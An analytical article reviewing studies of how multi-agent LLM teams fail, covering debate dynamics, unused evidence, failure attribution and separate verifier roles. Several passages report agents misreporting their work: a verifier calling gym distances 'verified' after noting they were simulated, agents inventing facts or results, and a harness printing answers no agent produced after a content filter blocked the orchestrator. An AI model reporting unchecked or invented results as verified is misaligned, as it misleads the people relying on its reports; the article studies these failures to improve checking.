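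A smaller part of the study allows a fairer comparison. The researchers selected 152 pairs of debates, each with one correct and one incorrect debate on the same question. Another model, gpt-6-luna, labelled all 304 debates without seeing the outcome. It found premature consensus in 134, split nearly evenly between correct and incorrect debates. The same was true of failed recovery after disagreement, which the researchers had to redefine because the original definition referred to the correct answer.

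The large gap in the earlier table therefore almost disappears when the annotator knows neither outcome and the questions are the same. This smaller comparison doesn't prove that early agreement is harmless, because the definitions also changed somewhat and the paired questions were ones that agents could get either right or wrong. But it does mean that the difference between 20% and 71% can't be used to measure the harm from premature consensus.

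Similarly, the researchers caution that the order of the faults does not show which one causes the other. After premature consensus, agents ignored a correction in 16.5% of debates, 1.62 times the rate from the same round onwards in debates without premature consensus. That is plausible, since a group that has already agreed has little reason to reopen the question. After ignoring a correction, agents also reached premature consensus 1.22 times as often as in the comparison debates. Both faults may be more likely in difficult debates.

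### When one agent is right

The researchers also recorded each agent's answer in every round of the debates, which provides evidence that does not depend on anyone's labels. The initial majority was wrong in 61% of debates, and the group reached the right answer in about a third of these. When the initial majority was right, the group kept the right answer 91% of the time.

Agents who started with the correct answer but were in the minority had less success as the group grew:

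| Agents | Correct minority, right final answer | Correct minority, wrong final answer | Share ending right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9% of debates | 11.4% of debates | 41% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 14.7% | 22% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 17.7% | 12% |

A lone agent with the right answer is outnumbered two to one in a group of three and six to one in a group of seven. Following the majority is often sensible when the right answer is unknown, and agents that gave way to every objection would lose many correct answers. According to *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, earlier work by Wynn and colleagues found that debate can lower accuracy because agents abandon correct answers after reading those of others.

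Agents seem to struggle mainly with recognising good feedback. Only five of the 3,211 failed debates were labelled as cases of agents dogmatically refusing to revise their answers. In the self-preference experiment described earlier, models showed little or no resistance to corrections when a program had confirmed that they were right.

Agents' stated confidence is a poor guide to which agent to follow. It rose by an average of 10.5 points in debates that ended in a wrong answer, compared with 5.5 points in debates that ended in a right one. By the last round, agents reported 89% confidence when the debate ended wrong and 93% when it ended right.

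Agreement is more useful when it comes before the agents have read each other's answers. Debates that ended after one round reached the correct answer about 82% of the time, compared with 46% for longer debates. Easy questions probably explain much of this difference.

Results also varied by type of question. Correct minorities did especially badly on ethical judgements, where they ended up with a wrong group answer in 28.8% of debates and a right one in only 1.9%. On medical questions, the group recovered from a wrong initial majority in 56% of debates, although a correct minority was present in only about 2%. Persuasion by a correct minority therefore cannot explain most of these recoveries. One possible explanation is that agents who had not yet committed to an answer were counted as part of the wrong majority. Half of the medical debates included at least one response without a definite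 answer.

### Changing the team or giving it evidence

The researchers also compared teams that worked on the same questions and differed in only one respect. Access to supporting documents had by far the largest effect. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts, it reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%.

Changes to the team had much less effect. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became less common, but the larger groups overruled correct minorities more often and recovered less often after an agent had declined to answer. Adding a supervisor reduced switching back and forth between answers but did not reduce overall failure. Assigning explicit roles, such as skeptic and verifier, had no detectable effect. None of these changes significantly altered how often agents ignored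 corrections.

Roles can nevertheless look effective in the raw results. These are average accuracies over four combinations of models:

| Team | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Agents see only the question | 36% | 15% |
| Agents have roles, and some see documents | 72% | 41% |
| Agents share documents or tools | 76% | 51% |

Teams with roles did far better than teams that saw only the question, but some agents in the teams with roles also had documents. Giving every agent the evidence worked better still. On the ethics questions, accuracy averaged 61.5% with and without roles.

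These comparisons have limits. Most configurations used only 100 questions, so they could miss a small benefit. The agents ran on open models of 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, and several of the models were small. The researchers also report more recovery failures in teams that used a single model than in mixed teams. That would fit the evidence that similar models miss the same errors, but the two kinds of team answered different questions, so the comparison is unreliable.

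Debate also differs from a programmer working with a reviewer. Debaters all propose answers to the same question, and a majority can outvote a correct one. In ChatDev, only the programmer has to change its work, and no vote can overrule the reviewer. The researchers acknowledge that their data do not fully cover software development or long tasks in which agents interact mainly through files and tools.

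### Evidence that the agents had but did not use

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* studies teams of agents that divide the work. Its 95 failed runs include a few MAST traces, 29 runs from Magentic-One, and 59 from CaptainAgent, an AG2 system in which a manager assembles a group of specialists. The Magentic-One and CaptainAgent runs come from Who&When, a public collection of failures in answering questions from GAIA and AssistantBench.

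For each run, Claude traced the earliest error that led to the failure and recorded whether anything in the log contradicted that error before the failure. The log contained such evidence in 68 runs (72%), but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

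Agents rarely objected to each other's work. In 29 runs, an agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem. Seventeen of these warnings came from the agent that had made the error or from its orchestrator, nine from a tool or verifier, and only three from another agent. In 14 further runs, an agent merely expressed uncertainty, for instance by writing "please verify", and no agent followed up.

The teams responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. None of the responses fully removed the error, though four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but not the mistaken belief behind it, so the team repeated the same loop in a slightly different form.

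The way the study selected its cases made it almost inevitable that the errors it recorded would be uncorrected. It included only failed runs and recorded errors that contributed to the failure. If a team had completely corrected its only serious error, it would probably have succeeded and would not be in the sample. In some of these runs, agents did repair errors before a different one caused the failure. Measuring how often feedback works requires successful runs as well.

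Some teams also lost the chance to respond. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When (45%), the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator and ended its work. In 25 of these, the harness, the program that runs the agents, then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The researchers found these cases by searching the logs for text, so the counts do not depend on Claude's judgement. In 21 of the 25, the collection's human annotators attributed the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator.

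Such answers ended 55% of the Magentic-One runs that Claude examined. The agents in those runs might have used the contradicting evidence if they had continued. But Magentic-One's errors typically persisted for 18 steps before the failure, so many of these teams had already had time to respond.

### Why the counts differ

The counts of unused feedback range from about 1% to 63% of runs:

| Runs | What counts | Share of runs |
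|---|---|---|
| MAST, CodeLlama (200) | Ignoring another agent's input | 41% |
| MAST, Qwen2.5-Coder (200) | The same | 7% |
| MAST, other models (1,242) | The same | About 1% at most |
| Failed debates (3,211) | Ignoring a correction or warning, or barely acting on it | 22–37% |
| The 95 failed runs | Not acting on evidence that contradicted the error | 63% |

Differences in definitions explain much of this range. Claude also gave the 95 runs MAST labels, with an average of 2.9 per run. The published table lists every failure mode that Claude found in at least five runs, and ignored input is not among them. So Claude found unused evidence in 60 runs but ignored input in fewer than five, even though it read the same logs.

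These results are compatible because MAST's category of ignored input covers only input from other agents, not a web page or tool result that contradicts an agent's belief. If a verifier sees such evidence and approves the work anyway, the more obvious MAST label is incorrect verification, which Claude assigned to 44 of the runs. Ignored input can therefore be rare even when agents often disregard evidence.

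The type of task also affects the count. In a debate, agents read each other's answers after every round, so they have many opportunities to ignore a correct one. In a team that divides up the work, an agent may never receive an objection because no other agent has checked its work. The MAST data also include successful runs, while the two later studies calculate their shares from failures alone.

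None of these counts shows how likely an agent is to act on a correct objection. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many correct objections the agents received, including those that led to a correction. In the 42 ChatDev traces where CodeLlama ignored input, it might have ignored one comment out of ten or every comment it received. Researchers would also need to count incorrect objections, because an agent that accepts every comment will damage good work. The record of initial minorities in the debates comes closest to such a measure, although those agents were competing with a majority rather than reviewing someone else's work.

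### Controls that could have reached the errors

For each of the 95 failed runs, Claude also judged which kinds of control could have detected the error and acted on the part of the system it affected. It could name several controls per run but only one as the most direct. The most relevant ones are:

| Control | Could have reached the error | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence | 74% of runs | 11 runs |
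| A description of the task and its limits, fixed at the start | 67% | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% | 17 |
| Rules for detecting stalled work and stopping | 40% | 14 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | 33% | 0 |
| Tests | 21% | 8 |

These are Claude's judgements about what might have helped. The researchers did not rerun the teams with any of the controls, and they did not measure whether human annotators would agree with Claude.

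An independent judge covers the most runs, but agents can ignore its verdict unless the judge can block the work or make an agent change it. Magentic-One illustrates the risk, since its new plans often kept the belief that had caused a loop. Requiring a source for each stored fact keeps unsupported claims out of the record, so no agent has to act on an objection later. This requirement was the most direct control mainly in runs where an agent had invented a fact or result.

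Going back to an earlier point in the run would help less often. Claude judged that restoring the agent's state from just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would have restarted with the same fault.

Another possibility is to intervene before the agents settle on an answer. The Virginia Tech researchers trained a program to predict premature consensus one round ahead, using only patterns in the agents' answers and confidence. It flagged 69% of the debates that later reached premature consensus, and 60% of the debates it flagged went on to do so. The researchers did not test whether acting on the warnings would produce better answers. Since premature consensus was about equally common in debates that ended in correct and incorrect answers in this experiment, reopening the discussion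 after every warning could also lead agents to abandon correct answers.

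## Whether verification failures explain why runs fail

A fault can appear often in failed runs without causing them to fail. The cause is especially hard to judge for verification failures, because a check usually comes after another agent has made a mistake. The blame could go to the agent that made the mistake or to the one that failed to catch it.

### The argument that the verifier is always at fault

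Cemri and colleagues reject the argument that every failure is the verifier's fault. That argument assumes a perfect verifier would make all failures "detectable and thus avoidable".

The argument is weakest where it infers that a detectable failure was avoidable. A verifier can reject a bad result, but some agent still has to produce a better one. In one AppWorld run, the supervisor told the phone agent to log in with the user's email address. The phone agent read in the documentation that the username was a phone number, but it used the email address anyway and then reported that the login details were wrong. After a few more attempts, the supervisor marked the task as failed. That verdict was correct, so a perfect verifier would have agreed with it. The team needed the phone agent to tell the supervisor that the username was a phone number.

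Repeated runs can show roughly how many failures would remain with a perfect verifier. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) used ITBench, an IBM benchmark in which agents investigate faults in cloud computing systems. The agent receives logs, alerts and other records, and must name the component that caused the fault. In one scenario, a configuration change makes a traffic generator send far more requests, which overload another component, so the symptoms appear in a component that didn't cause the fault.

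Each model investigated 35 incidents three times. A perfect verifier that chose among the three diagnoses would succeed whenever at least one of them was right:

| Model | Cause found in most of the three runs | Cause found in at least one run | Incidents a perfect verifier could not rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74% | 94% | 6% |
| Kimi K2 | 29% | 49% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6% | 29% | 71% |
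| GPT-5.1 | 11% | 23% | 77% |

For Gemini 3 Flash, the argument is nearly right, since a perfect verifier would prevent most of the failures. The other three models would still fail on at least half of the incidents, even with a perfect verifier, because there was no correct diagnosis for it to choose. More attempts, or a verifier that explained what was wrong, might prevent some of these failures. The figures also don't measure the best the models can do, because GPT-5.1 found far more causes in a redesigned system that directed its search.

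A perfect verifier is also unrealistic for this kind of work. Jha and colleagues point out that confirming a diagnosis would require trying the repair, which is risky on a live system.

Cemri and colleagues reply to the argument by calling verification "the last line of defense", since other faults cause harm earlier. They also limit their verification category to cases where the result of a check could have helped the system. The phone login would not qualify, because its failure was already evident to the team.

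### What introduced the error and what let it through

The reply is reasonable, but it leaves open how to divide the blame when an early error and a poor check both contributed. One ChatDev task asked for a chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, such as "Ke8". The program required the coordinates of the starting and ending squares. The programmer introduced this error, and the reviewer and tester didn't catch it. Cemri and colleagues use the run as an example of disobeying the task specification, although comparing the program with the request would have exposed the problem.

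When a programmer makes an error and the checker misses it, the resulting failure has no single correct explanation. For example, suppose that 60% of a team's programs contain a serious error, that the checker misses half of these, and that the programmer repairs every error the checker finds. The team then delivers a faulty program in 30% of runs (0.6 × 0.5).

- A perfect programmer would reduce this to zero.
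- A perfect checker would also reduce it to zero.
- Halving the programmer's error rate, or halving the share of errors the checker misses, would reduce it to 15%.

Each failure requires both bad programming and bad checking, so the logic of the verifier argument attributes all the failures to each fault, and the two shares add up to 200%. It is more useful for a developer to ask how far failures would fall for a given amount of work on either one. The answer depends on the task. A program can easily test whether a chess game accepts the move "Ke8", while finding the cause of a cloud failure may take as much work as the original investigation.

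At least one fault in MAST's verification category, premature termination, introduces an error as well as letting existing ones through. An agent that stops too early leaves the work unfinished, so the run can fail even when everything the agents have done so far is correct.

The MAST labels can't separate these roles, because they apply to a whole trace. If a trace has labels for disobeying the task and for incorrect verification, the check may have missed that violation or something unrelated. In the first version of the paper, traces with system design failures also tended to have verification failures (a correlation of 0.52), and Cemri and colleagues suggest that one failure may lead to another. But the correlations in the third version were much lower, and neither set of correlations shows which failure came first.

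### The earliest decisive step

Failure attribution tries to identify one agent and one step as responsible for a failed run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task and the Who&When collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Each failure is annotated with the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive error.

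Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, use the same dataset and define the decisive step as the earliest one at which correcting a single action would turn the failure into a success. In symbols, let *τ* be the log of a failed run, and let *R*(*τ*, *t*) be the run that would have followed if the agent acting at step *t* had done the ideal thing. The decisive step is:

*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which *R*(*τ*, *t*) succeeds

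The responsible agent is the one that acted at *t*\*.

This definition tends to blame producers because they act before checkers. In the example of the chess program with illegal bishop moves, several corrections would have saved the run:

| Step | What happened | Would correcting this step alone save the run? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The programmer lets bishops jump over other pieces | Yes |
| 2 | The reviewer approves the code | Yes, if the programmer then repairs it |
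| 3 | The tester runs the program and reports no problem | Yes, if the programmer then repairs it |

All three steps meet the condition, and the programmer's is chosen because it is the earliest. If the definition used the latest such step instead, the tester's would be chosen for the same run. Choosing the earliest step makes sense for a developer who wants to stop errors at their source. But a dataset labelled this way can't show whether producers or checkers matter more, because the definition assigns most cases like this one to the producer.

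A second error by the programmer can shift responsibility to the reviewer. Suppose the programmer also gets castling wrong, in a later step but still before the review. Correcting either error alone would leave the other, so the earliest single correction that saves the run is now a review that finds both. The reviewer has done no worse at its job of finding whatever errors are there, but it now gets the blame because the programmer made more mistakes.

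Missing checks pose a different problem, because if no agent had the job of checking, there is no reviewer's step to correct. An annotator might instead choose the step where an agent declared the work complete, or the earlier step where the error was made.

Attributing failures is also difficult for automated methods. Zhang and colleagues report a best accuracy of 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the responsible step. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, strong reasoning models at the time, were not accurate enough for practical use. A reviewer often acts directly after a programmer, so an attribution that is off by one step can confuse an error in producing the work with an error in checking it.

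Work from 2026 improves the methods but does less to resolve this problem. In Xia and colleagues' system, one model suggests which agent and step caused the failure, and several evaluators then reread the log with that suggestion. The evaluators vote on an answer, with votes weighted by their stated confidence, and the researchers use the result to train the first model further. Xia and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier methods on Who&When, but only after this training. Neither the first model's suggestion nor the evaluators' vote was accurate enough on its own, so adding reviewers was not sufficient here either.

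Xia and colleagues' model estimates from the log what would have happened if the action had been corrected, without rerunning the team. Other researchers do rerun the team, but Xia and colleagues consider the results unstable, because changing one step also changes the later prompts, the tool results and how the agents coordinate. They add that human annotators often disagree about such cases. Identifying the "decisive" step therefore usually depends on a judgement about a run that never took place.

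VerifyMAS, by Qiao and colleagues, makes a more helpful change by allowing several pairs of agents and errors for the same run. The programmer can be responsible for the illegal moves and the reviewer for missing them. The method first checks the whole log for evidence of each type of error, and only then looks for the agents responsible. Qiao and colleagues argue that starting with individual agents misses errors visible only across several agents' messages. Many missing checks should be among these errors.

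The model can also label the evidence for an error, or the error's effect on the result, as unclear. This avoids forcing each failure into a single explanation. However, a list of every agent that contributed to a failure doesn't show how many runs would have succeeded with better checking.

### Verification faults in successful runs

Another approach is to compare successful and failed runs. If verification failures determine whether a run fails, they should be much more common in failed runs. Cemri and colleagues made this comparison for ChatDev and MetaGPT, without telling the LLM annotator which runs had succeeded.

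The published percentages fit 10 successful and 20 failed runs for ChatDev, and 12 successful and 18 failed runs for MetaGPT. Cemri and colleagues do not state these group sizes, but each pair adds up to the 30 graded runs per system described earlier. The counts in brackets follow from this inference:

| Failure mode | ChatDev, successful | ChatDev, failed | MetaGPT, successful | MetaGPT, failed |
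|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect verification | 20.0% (2) | 25.0% (5) | 16.7% (2) | 27.8% (5) |
| No or incomplete verification | 10.0% (1) | 10.0% (2) | 16.7% (2) | 5.6% (1) |
| Premature termination | 0% (0) | 5.0% (1) | 0% (0) | 5.6% (1) |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 0% (0) | 10.0% (2) | 0% (0) | 11.1% (2) |

Cemri and colleagues conclude that missing and incorrect checks are often non-fatal. They describe unawareness of termination conditions and information withholding as "critical bugs" that appear almost only in failed runs.

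The groups are too small to support either conclusion firmly. Across both systems, incorrect verification appears in 10 of 38 failed runs (26%) and 4 of 22 successful ones (18%). A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 percentage points lower in failed runs to 29 points higher, so the data are consistent with both a strong link to failure and no link.

The supposedly critical faults are even rarer. Unawareness of termination conditions appears in four runs, all of which failed. If the label were unrelated to the outcome, all four would still be among the failed runs about 15% of the time. Information withholding appears in two runs, and the chance that both would be among the failures is about 40%.

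A fault that appears in successful runs may still be dangerous, because a poor check that does no harm when the work is already correct may let a faulty program through on the next task. A fairer test would look only at runs in which the producer made a serious error and compare how often the team recovered after good and bad checks, but the published table does not allow this comparison.

Comparing whole systems doesn't show a simple link between verification failures and failed runs either. On the same 100 programming tasks with GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 1.56 times as many verification failures as ChatDev, but 60–68% fewer failures in the other two categories. In the smaller set of graded runs, MetaGPT succeeded 12 times, compared with 10 for ChatDev. MetaGPT's better work before the check may have compensated for its weaker checking, but a difference of two runs could easily be chance.

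### Verification faults in incident investigations

The incident investigations appear to contradict MAST's conclusion. Jha and colleagues found incorrect verification much more often in failed runs than in successful ones. The last three columns of this table are estimates:

| Model | Label in failed runs | Label in successful runs | All runs that fail | Runs with the label that fail | Runs without the label that fail |
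|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% | 25% | 60% | 11% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% | 71% | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% | 88% | 93% | 46% |

The estimates treat the average share of true causes that each model found, reported in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026), as its share of successful runs. By this measure, the label is much more useful for some models than for others. For Gemini 3 Flash, about 25% of all runs fail, compared with about 60% of runs with the label. For GPT-OSS-120B, the label adds little because most runs fail anyway, but its absence is informative.

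Each run had a single agent, built with OpenAI's Codex software, that alternated between reasoning and using tools. Incorrect verification in these runs means that the agent misjudged its own diagnosis, so the result is not direct evidence about a reviewer or tester checking another agent's work. The agents also could not try out a repair because they worked from saved records.

The sample sizes are also uncertain. The main experiments had 105 runs per model, but Jha and colleagues do not report how many they labelled. They counted 36 cases of step repetition for Gemini 3 Flash, and found it in 71% of the model's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. If they counted each run once, these figures imply that they labelled only 51 to 61 runs, of which perhaps 12 to 15 failed. Sebin and colleagues labelled 100 runs for Gemini 3 Flash and 105 for each of the other models, and report the same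 52-point gap for Gemini. Small samples alone are unlikely to explain gaps this large in all three models.

The label's definition is a bigger problem. Jha and colleagues describe incorrect verification as a case where the agent "incorrectly validates erroneous output". Almost any confident wrong diagnosis fits that description, while a correct final diagnosis does not, so a gap between failed and successful runs follows partly from the definition. MAST's own definition, inadequate validation of crucial information, can apply equally well to a successful run.

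Verification failures are labelled in 26% of the failed ChatDev and MetaGPT runs but in 66–94% of the failed investigations. The way failures are labelled may explain much of this conflict. MAST usually classifies a failure by its origin, so an annotator may label a programming error without also labelling the check that missed it. By contrast, an investigation ends with one diagnosis, and accepting a wrong one is easy to label as a verification error. Differences between the models and tasks probably contribute too.

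Neither IBM study states whether the annotator knew which runs had failed. Knowing this could widen the gap, as it may have done in the debate study. Jha and colleagues also present a breakdown of all 14 failure modes in their own runs, but its percentages match those in the third version of the MAST paper, apart from rounding, and probably come from it. This does not undermine the rates for failed and successful runs, which are separate figures.

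The accounts of the IBM and Berkeley analysis disagree about whether verification failures are fatal. In December 2025, Cemri, Pan and colleagues called these failures "near-universal" but listed confusion about when to stop and actions that contradict the agent's reasoning as the fatal faults. In February 2026, Sebin and colleagues called incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure for all three models and described it as fatal, but later in the same article they listed it among the faults a system can recover from.

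The reported figures for Kimi K2 don't support the claim about all three models. The increases are 46% for premature termination and 43% for unawareness of termination conditions. If these are percentage-point differences, like the 52% reported for Gemini, both are larger than Kimi's 40-point gap for incorrect verification. For Kimi, errors in deciding when to stop may predict failure better than incorrect verification does.

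### What the investigators missed first

Even a label that predicts failure may mark the point where an earlier error went undetected. Jha and colleagues traced the errors that came before agents accepted their diagnoses. Often an agent had never looked at the faulty component, although the system's dependency map linked it to the symptoms. In other cases the relevant records existed but the agent had not fetched them. It was rare for an agent to have the right evidence and ignore it, unlike the teams in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, which often had contradicting evidence.

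A verifier that reread only the evidence an agent had collected could therefore find the diagnosis convincing. To catch the error, it would have to notice that the search was incomplete and investigate further. The tasks are hard enough that agents could easily miss evidence. Frontier models scored below 50% on Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), a benchmark built on the same incident data.

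Jha and colleagues changed how an agent investigated incidents without adding a verifier. They reordered the steps so that the agent followed paths from the symptoms to the cause, but gave it no new information. The share of incidents that a model solved in most of its runs improved by 14–70%, depending on the model. The ordering relied on knowing the cause in advance, so an agent could not use it in practice. But the experiment shows that improving how an agent does its task can prevent failures that an annotator might otherwise attribute to bad checking. Measuring the effect of better checking requires changing only the checker.

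## Separate roles as a remedy

The usual remedy for poor checking is to add an agent that only checks. Cemri and colleagues tried this in AG2 and strengthened the existing checks in ChatDev. Later studies compare teams with single agents that have the same computing budget. They also compare reviewers that run on the producer's model with reviewers that run on a different one.

### What a separate role changes

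An agent that has just written a chess program still has its own reasoning in its context, including any wrong assumption about how bishops move. A separate reviewer can start without that reasoning and be instructed to look for faults, while the programmer's job is to deliver a program. If the workflow also lets the reviewer reject the program, the team can't finish by ignoring an error the reviewer found.

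Assigning a separate reviewer does not guarantee that errors are caught. ChatDev's programmer and reviewer run on the same model, so if the model misunderstands a rule of chess, both are likely to get it wrong. A reviewer may also lack the information it needs, such as the result of running the program. In ChatDev's original workflow, a review ends after two rounds without code changes, even if the reviewer still has objections.

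Presenting the work as somebody else's may not help much either. In *Verification Mirage*, the study of medical images described earlier, verifiers favoured their own wrong answers even though the researchers did not tell them which model had produced each one. This held for every verifier after the researchers adjusted for how lenient it was in general and how readily verifiers accepted each model's errors. The result suggests that the bias comes from something in the answer rather than from information about which model wrote it, in which case calling the verifier a "reviewer" would not remove the bias.

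### A verifier for mathematics problems

Cemri and colleagues tested a separate verifier in AG2 on 200 randomly chosen problems from GSM-Plus, a collection of school mathematics problems altered to make them trickier. In the original AG2 setup, a student agent works with an assistant agent that can run Python code.

They tried two changes. The first kept the pair of agents but rewrote the prompt to tell the assistant, in a section headed "VERIFICATION", to verify its solution step by step before giving an answer. The second replaced the pair with three agents: a problem solver that reasons without tools, a coder that writes and runs a program, and a verifier that evaluates both solutions. The verifier has to wait until it has received both, and only it can end the conversation, so it can refuse to accept a solution.

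The accuracies are averages over six repetitions:

| Version | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Original pair, prompt with a verification section | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Separate solver, coder and verifier | 85.50% | 88.83% |

With GPT-4, the team with a verifier solved only 1.5 more problems out of 200 than the original pair, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.4). With GPT-4o, it solved about nine more, and both changes gave a statistically significant improvement (*p* = 0.03). If the test compared the repetitions in pairs, 0.03 is the lowest value possible with six pairs, which would mean the new version did better every time. That is good evidence of a consistent gain on these problems, but weaker evidence of a gain on others.

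The separate verifier never did better than the instruction to self-check. With GPT-4 it did clearly worse, and with GPT-4o the two versions differed by only two answers out of 1,200. This is surprising because models have been poor judges of their own work in other studies.

One possible explanation is that the rewritten prompt, besides changing the checking, added the instruction described earlier to answer "None" if a problem lacked necessary data. If ten of the 200 problems were unsolvable, like the one about gift bows, this instruction alone could account for the five-point gain.

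The verifier's prompt included the same instruction and a warning never to rely on values the agents had assumed. The warning applies to the aquarium problem, where the assistant invented a price for the fish. So neither change isolates the effect of checking. The three-agent version also added a second way of solving each problem.

A sample conversation from the three-agent team shows how little a separate role may add. The agents had to work out how many times a girl must mow the lawn to afford a jacket and two pairs of shoes. The solver correctly answered 17. The coder had instructions to solve the problem independently, but it had already seen the solver's answer and wrote that its program should return 17 and confirm that answer. The program returned 17, and the verifier declared that the final answer without commenting on the reasoning in either solution.

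The coder had the expected result in advance, so its agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. If the solver had misread the problem, the coder could have written a program based on the same misreading. Nothing went wrong in this case, and one conversation may not be typical.

### Sharper roles and a review loop in ChatDev

The ChatDev experiment used GPT-4o and two sets of tasks. One contained the 32 small programs, such as a chess game and a body-mass calculator, from the experiment with new role prompts described earlier. The other was HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 short programming problems.

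| Version | 32 small programs | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% (8) | 89.6% |
| Rewritten role prompts | 34.4% (11) | 90.3% |
| Review loop | 40.6% (13) | 91.5% |

Cemri and colleagues rewrote the prompts of the programmer, reviewer and CTO as well as those of the CEO and tester. The programmer's new prompt told it to make sure the code met the customer's specifications, so some of the gain may come from better programs rather than better checks. The reviewer's new prompt mentioned bugs, performance and coding standards, but did not tell it to compare the program with the request.

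Work originally moved forward from design to testing. The review loop lets it go back, and the process ends only when the CTO agent confirms that the team has properly satisfied all the reviews, or after a maximum number of rounds.

This gives the reviewer's objections more force, because the programmer can no longer finish by ignoring them until the limit is reached. However, it doesn't make the reviewer notice more errors. If no reviewer mentions the illegal bishop moves, the CTO can truthfully confirm that the team has dealt with every comment.

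The paper's main text attributes the gain of 15.6 percentage points to "adding a high-level task objective verification step", but the appendix's detailed account of the experiment mentions only the loop and the CTO's confirmation. The CTO may have compared the programs with the original requests before confirming, but the description doesn't establish that. The result is therefore weak evidence that high-level checks themselves help.

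Cemri and colleagues also do not say whether the loop version used the rewritten prompts or how much more computing it needed. A loop gives the programmer more attempts, which could help even if the reviews were mediocre.

The numbers are also small, and the largest gain is five programs out of 32. At best, the loop version solved the eight tasks the old version had solved and five more. If neither version were better, all five differences would favour the same version about 6% of the time. The evidence is weaker if the loop version failed any of those eight tasks. On HumanEval, the loop's gain is about three problems. Cemri and colleagues do not consider the improvements substantial either.

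They also had the LLM annotator label runs of ChatDev and AG2 from before and after the changes. It found fewer faults after each change, and they conclude that reorganising the agents was more effective than rewriting the prompts in both systems. The accuracies for AG2 do not support this. The rewritten prompt did better with GPT-4 and equally well with GPT-4o, so fewer recorded faults did not mean more correct answers. This may be because the annotator is less likely to report a missing check when an agent called "Verifier" has the last word.

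### MetaGPT and ChatDev compared

When both simulated software companies ran on GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 1.56 times as many verification failures as ChatDev. Cemri and colleagues link this to their workflows. ChatDev has separate phases for reviewing and testing, while MetaGPT relies more on standard operating procedures, which are written instructions for each role. These may help the agents follow the specification without ensuring that any of them checks the result.

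The explanation is reasonable, but the two systems differ in many other ways, including their prompts and how their agents exchange information. The programmer in a published MetaGPT log is named "SimpleCoder", so the experiments may have used a reduced version of MetaGPT with fewer checks.

The runs with open models allow the same comparison. This table gives the number of traces with each label, out of 100:

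| System and model | No or incomplete verification | Incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, Qwen2.5-Coder | 16 | 12 |
| MetaGPT, Qwen2.5-Coder | 51 | 32 |
| ChatDev, CodeLlama | 67 | 69 |
| MetaGPT, CodeLlama | 55 | 56 |

With Qwen2.5-Coder, MetaGPT has about three times as many of these labels as ChatDev, which matches the GPT-4o result. With CodeLlama, however, ChatDev has more of both. If the review phases themselves prevented verification failures, they should have helped with both models. A model as weak as CodeLlama-7B may not be able to write a useful review even when the workflow requires one.

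ChatDev's advantage with Qwen2.5-Coder may also have a drawback. The annotator marked nearly all of those runs for repeating steps and for not recognising when to stop. Agents that keep returning to the same work have many chances to check it, but use more time and money. Cemri and colleagues do not report how many programs from the open-model runs worked, so it is unclear whether ChatDev's lower counts meant better software.

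They also note that ChatDev and MetaGPT generally have fewer total failures than the other systems, and take this as a sign that explicit verifiers help. But the systems worked on different tasks, and the chart behind this claim carries a note that it is not a performance comparison.

### Single agents and teams with equal budgets

Adding a verifier increases the amount of computation a team uses, and that alone may explain why the team beats a single agent. In a fair test, the single agent can use as much computation for its own reasoning as the whole team uses.

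In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) made this comparison with limits on thinking tokens, the pieces of text a model produces while reasoning. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The members of a team had to share the same number of tokens that a single agent could use alone.

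Three of their five team designs include some form of checking:

- In the team with roles, two solvers answer the question, a fact extractor lists the important facts, and a skeptic points out pitfalls and other interpretations. Another call combines their work.
- In the debate, two agents answer separately and then criticise each other's answers.
- In the ensemble, several agents answer separately and a judge picks the best answer.

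The sequential team has no checker. A planner divides the question into steps, and one agent after another works through them. The table shows average accuracy over the four models and both sets of questions:

| Design | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 42.6% |
| Team with roles | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.8% | 42.3% |
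| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 42.0% |
| Ensemble with judge | 28.0% | 33.3% | 37.2% | 42.0% |
| Sequential team | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.9% | 38.7% |

The single agent has a clear lead at 1,000 tokens, but the three designs with checking have almost caught up at 10,000. The single agent gains little from a larger budget, so the teams close most of the gap once each member has enough tokens to reason.

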